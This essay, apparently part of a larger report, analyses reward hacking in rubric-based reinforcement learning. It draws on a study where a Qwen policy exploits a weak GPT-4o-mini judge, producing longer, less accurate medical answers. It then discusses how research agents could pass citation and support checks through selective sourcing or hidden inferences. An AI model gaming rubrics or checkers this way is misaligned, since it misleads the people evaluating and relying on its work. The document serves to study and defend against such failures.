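A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies it or because it leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of failure separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge that gave the reward was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers but was not used in training.

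Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
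| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The better judge greatly reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under GPT-4o-mini, so the problem wasn't limited to the smallest model.

Some of the rise may come from the judge's random mistakes rather than from exploitation. As real improvements run out, these mistakes make up a larger share of the judge's new credits, even if the policy has learned nothing about them. But an outside test confirms that the policy got worse. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained against GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316.

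The researchers had a model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, for example by listing two symptoms instead of the required three.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

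GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into single ones should therefore help with either judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. When GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising almost to the end.

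Before any training, the model in this test scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics when it could read them and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training against GPT-4o-mini never raised its score without the rubrics above 0.38. The model could already write most of what the criteria asked for, so a rubric score seems to depend largely on whether the model knows what the rubric's writer wanted to see.

### When the rubric is incomplete

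For the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained against GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
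|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while less than 9% was for avoiding faults. The trained model met more of the criteria for inclusion (42.5% by weight, up from 27.6%), and its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. It met slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding faults. The share of safety disclaimers it included rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the panel didn't rate its answers as safer.

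However, the judges that worked without the rubric were prompted to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, and to rate factual correctness by the number of errors, so they weren't neutral. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to have more false claims but not a higher rate of them. The trained model may therefore have been about as accurate per sentence as before, and made more errors only because its answers were longer. No people compared the whole answers, and there was only one training run per setting. Even so, all three judges agreed on the direction, and readers probably mind an answer that is nearly three times as long.

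On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects there to HealthBench's more balanced criteria. That balance can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, because the model in both tests was trained on the same unbalanced rubrics.

### Why a better judge can't supply a missing criterion

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine each require a particular fact, and one requires that the answer contain no false statements. Answer A has five of the facts and no errors, so it scores 6 out of 10. Answer B has eight of the facts and two false statements, so it scores 8. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would score B higher.

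Changing the weights could fix this case. If the criterion against errors carries a share *a* of the weight, and the nine facts split the rest, A wins when

$$a + \tfrac{5}{9}(1-a) > \tfrac{8}{9}(1-a)$$

which requires *a* to be above 25%. In the medical rubrics, all the criteria against faults together had 8.6%.

Changing a rubric's weights can't make up for a missing criterion. If the rubric doesn't score length, two answers with the same facts get the same advantage under GRPO, even if one is three times as long. If extra length makes it easier to include a requested fact, training favors longer answers.

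Evolving criteria can add missing checks, but only for faults that appear in some rollouts and not others. Suppose every rollout misses an important study because the search tool never returns it. The model that writes the criteria has no reason to mention the study. If it did, every rollout would score 0 on that criterion, and the program would discard the criterion for lack of variation.

### A report that passes every check

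Imagine that a town council asks a research agent whether to install cameras at its road junctions. The report has all the required sections, every citation resolves, and the support checker passes every sentence:

| Sentence in the report | Cited source | What the reader isn't told |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries fell in three towns after they installed cameras. | Figures from the three towns | The agent also found five towns where injuries didn't fall. |
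| Cameras pay for themselves within two years. | A camera manufacturer's website | No independent source gives this figure. |
| A national study found 25% fewer side-on collisions. | The study | It also found more rear-end collisions. |
| Cameras would prevent about 20 of the town's 80 injuries a year. | The study and the town's records | The 25% applies to one type of collision, but the 80 injuries come from all types. |

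The last sentence should fail, but a checker that finds both numbers and confirms that 25% of 80 is 20 could easily pass it.

**Selective sources.** The rollout record lists every page the agent opened, so a program can test the report's main conclusions against all of them, including those the report doesn't cite. A small checker such as MiniCheck can test whether any page supports the opposite of a conclusion, such as "Injuries did not fall after the town installed cameras." Three conclusions and 40 passages require 120 checks per report. At the 2024 prices given earlier, checking 512 rollouts per training step costs about $1 with MiniCheck and $500 with GPT-4.

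An agent can pass this check by searching less. If it stops after finding three favorable towns, its record contains no contrary evidence. The developer could run a separate search for each question, but search results change over time. *DR Tulu* sent 100 queries to Google twice within a short interval and found that the two top-ten lists shared 7.7 results on average. After a week, they shared only 6.0. A fixed collection of evidence for each question, like DeepRubric's, avoids this problem but has to be built before training begins.

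The quickest test for a weak source is to look up each citation once in a list of trusted and distrusted websites. *Deep FinResearch Bench* counts the US securities regulator, Reuters and companies' investor pages as high-trust, and X and Seeking Alpha as low-trust. But a source's reliability depends on the claim. A manufacturer's investor page is a good source for its revenue but a poor one for the benefits of its cameras. The benchmark also recognizes investor pages by an address that begins with "investor." or "ir.", and any website owner could set up such an address.

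A judge could instead check whether the source is the right kind for the claim. *DR Tulu* does this in a test on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, where a question may need a particular kind of evidence, such as experiments on patients' cells. This is much closer to what a careful reader wants, but an expert has to decide which kind of evidence each question needs.

Searching for independent confirmation, as in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, would probably expose the two-year claim, but it would take several searches. The result should stay separate from the support check. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares research reports, prompts its judge to give separate verdicts on the cited source and the fact, and forbids using extra sources to make up for a bad citation. The manufacturer's claim would get "supported" for the citation and probably "insufficient material"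 for the fact. These two verdicts are more useful to the council than one blended score.

A support checker looks for each of the report's sentences in the source, so it can't detect what the report left out. A developer can reverse the check by having a model list each source's main findings and then look for them in the report. The list can be stored and reused for every rollout that cites the source, so the added compute is modest. Deciding which omissions matter is harder. A long study may have 20 findings, and a good report on cameras would leave out most of them. To single out the rear-end collisions, a judge has to consider whether they might change the council's decision, which requires assessing the report as a whole.

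A rubric can settle this in advance if it contains a criterion such as "states that rear-end collisions rose". Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, pursue a related idea by rewarding answers for covering small pieces of information checked across several sources. They report better factual recall and faithfulness on two benchmarks. But the finding may be lost before the criterion is written. On average, a DeepRubric rubric draws on five of the narrowest questions in a tree, and the model that writes it may leave out what it treats as peripheral.

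Failing every inference that no source states would be a mistake, because drawing conclusions from several sources is much of the purpose of a research report. Under the *CompareDR* prompt, sources can support a claim jointly, but the judge must not fill in missing premises. For the injury figure, the missing premise is that cameras reduce all injuries as much as they reduce side-on collisions. A strong judge given both passages might notice it. The agent could help the judge by writing out its premises and calculation, though this would use some tokens and make the report slightly tedious.

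Outside arithmetic, it is hard to say when an inference stops being reasonable. *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark for the logic of research reports, describes logical quality as having several dimensions and no universal line between good and bad. It therefore collects people's preferences between reports and trains a judge on them. Such a judge may be useful, but it has no source to check against, and a reward built on it has the same weaknesses as any other learned preference. A simpler criterion can be met without saying much. In its test on gene variants, *DR Tulu* gives credit for synthesis if at least one statement relates several sources to each other, so "These studies agree" could be enough.

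### Tasks with little to check

Evidence is at least available for the council's question, but in other tasks the checkable statements may be the least important part of a good answer.

If someone asks whether to leave a secure job to care for a parent, a program can check what the answer says about the notice period and the rules on unpaid leave, but not whether it recognized that the person had already decided and wanted help telling an employer. The premises of an argument may have sources, but the weight given to each usually doesn't. An original analysis reaches a conclusion that nobody has published, so the more original it is, the less likely a support checker is to pass it.

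The support check is the wrong test for fiction. A story about a signalman on the night the Tay Bridge fell needs the right date, but the writer has to invent the signalman's thoughts. A program can count the words or confirm that the story is in the first person, but neither has much to do with whether anyone would want to read it.

Adding a support reward to such tasks can make the answers worse, depending on how the reward counts unsourced sentences. Suppose an answer to the question about leaving a job has six sourced facts and four sentences of advice.

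- If the advice counts as unsupported, the answer scores 60%, and deleting the advice raises its score to 100%.
- If the advice is left out of the count, the answer scores 100% either way. The support reward does no harm here, but it gives the policy no reason to improve the advice.
- If the advice gets full marks, the policy can protect a doubtful fact by wording it as advice. "You are entitled to six months' leave" becomes "You should think about taking your six months' leave."

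Leaving advice out of the count looks like the best choice, as long as another part of the reward assesses it.

There is some evidence that rewarding checkable content weakens other qualities. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, medical answers became more complete but less relevant. When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision and detail without relevance, their model added true facts that didn't answer the question. Both studies concern factual questions, where the answers mostly lost brevity and focus. Neither measured the effect on the quality of advice or plots, where the loss would probably be greater because less of the value is in facts that a checker can count.

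### Checks as a minimum standard

Checks can set a minimum standard, such as working citations and no unsupported facts, while a judge or a person assesses the rest. *DR³-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, divides the work roughly this way. One prompt asks whether each claim has support, another asks whether the report meets each requirement, and both allow only yes-or-no answers. A separate prompt asks a judge to assess the depth of the analysis.

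This arrangement removes one of the incentives that Mahmoud and colleagues observed. Once an answer passes the minimum standard, the checks give no further reward for adding sourced facts. The gene variant test in *DR Tulu* also suggests that checks work better as a minimum than as a ranking. DR Tulu's answers were competitive on source support, type of evidence and synthesis, but GPT-5 and Gemini systems recovered more of the facts that experts considered essential.

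The minimum has to include a check that cited pages support the claims beside them, since Onweller and colleagues found that working links to relevant pages often did not. It also has to allow for the judge's mistakes, because even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 28% of newly credited criteria.

The larger difficulty is the judge that assesses what the checks cannot measure. The Scale AI study does not show that a strong judge without a rubric would have prevented the decline. The panel detected the decline, but it only judged finished answers, and no policy had been trained against its judgments. When *DR Tulu* trained a model with one general judging prompt, the average score rose by 0.1 points, and scores fell on three of the four benchmarks. That run used GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker judge than the panel, so a better one might help more. Still, the result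 gives little reason to expect that a general judge can safely be used wherever the checks do not apply.

A judge without access to the sources would also miss most of what was wrong with the report on cameras, because the argument is clear and the citations are good. Giving the judge the other five towns' figures and the study's full findings would help more than having it reason longer about the report alone. *DR Tulu* applies the same principle in its search-based criteria, since the model that writes them has evidence that the policy may not have found.

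Human readers are a better safeguard against a judge model's biases, but they can't read 512 reports per training step. They can compare a small sample of the trained model's answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. If they preferred the original as often as the panel did, 78% of the time, 50 comparisons would almost certainly be enough to detect that preference.
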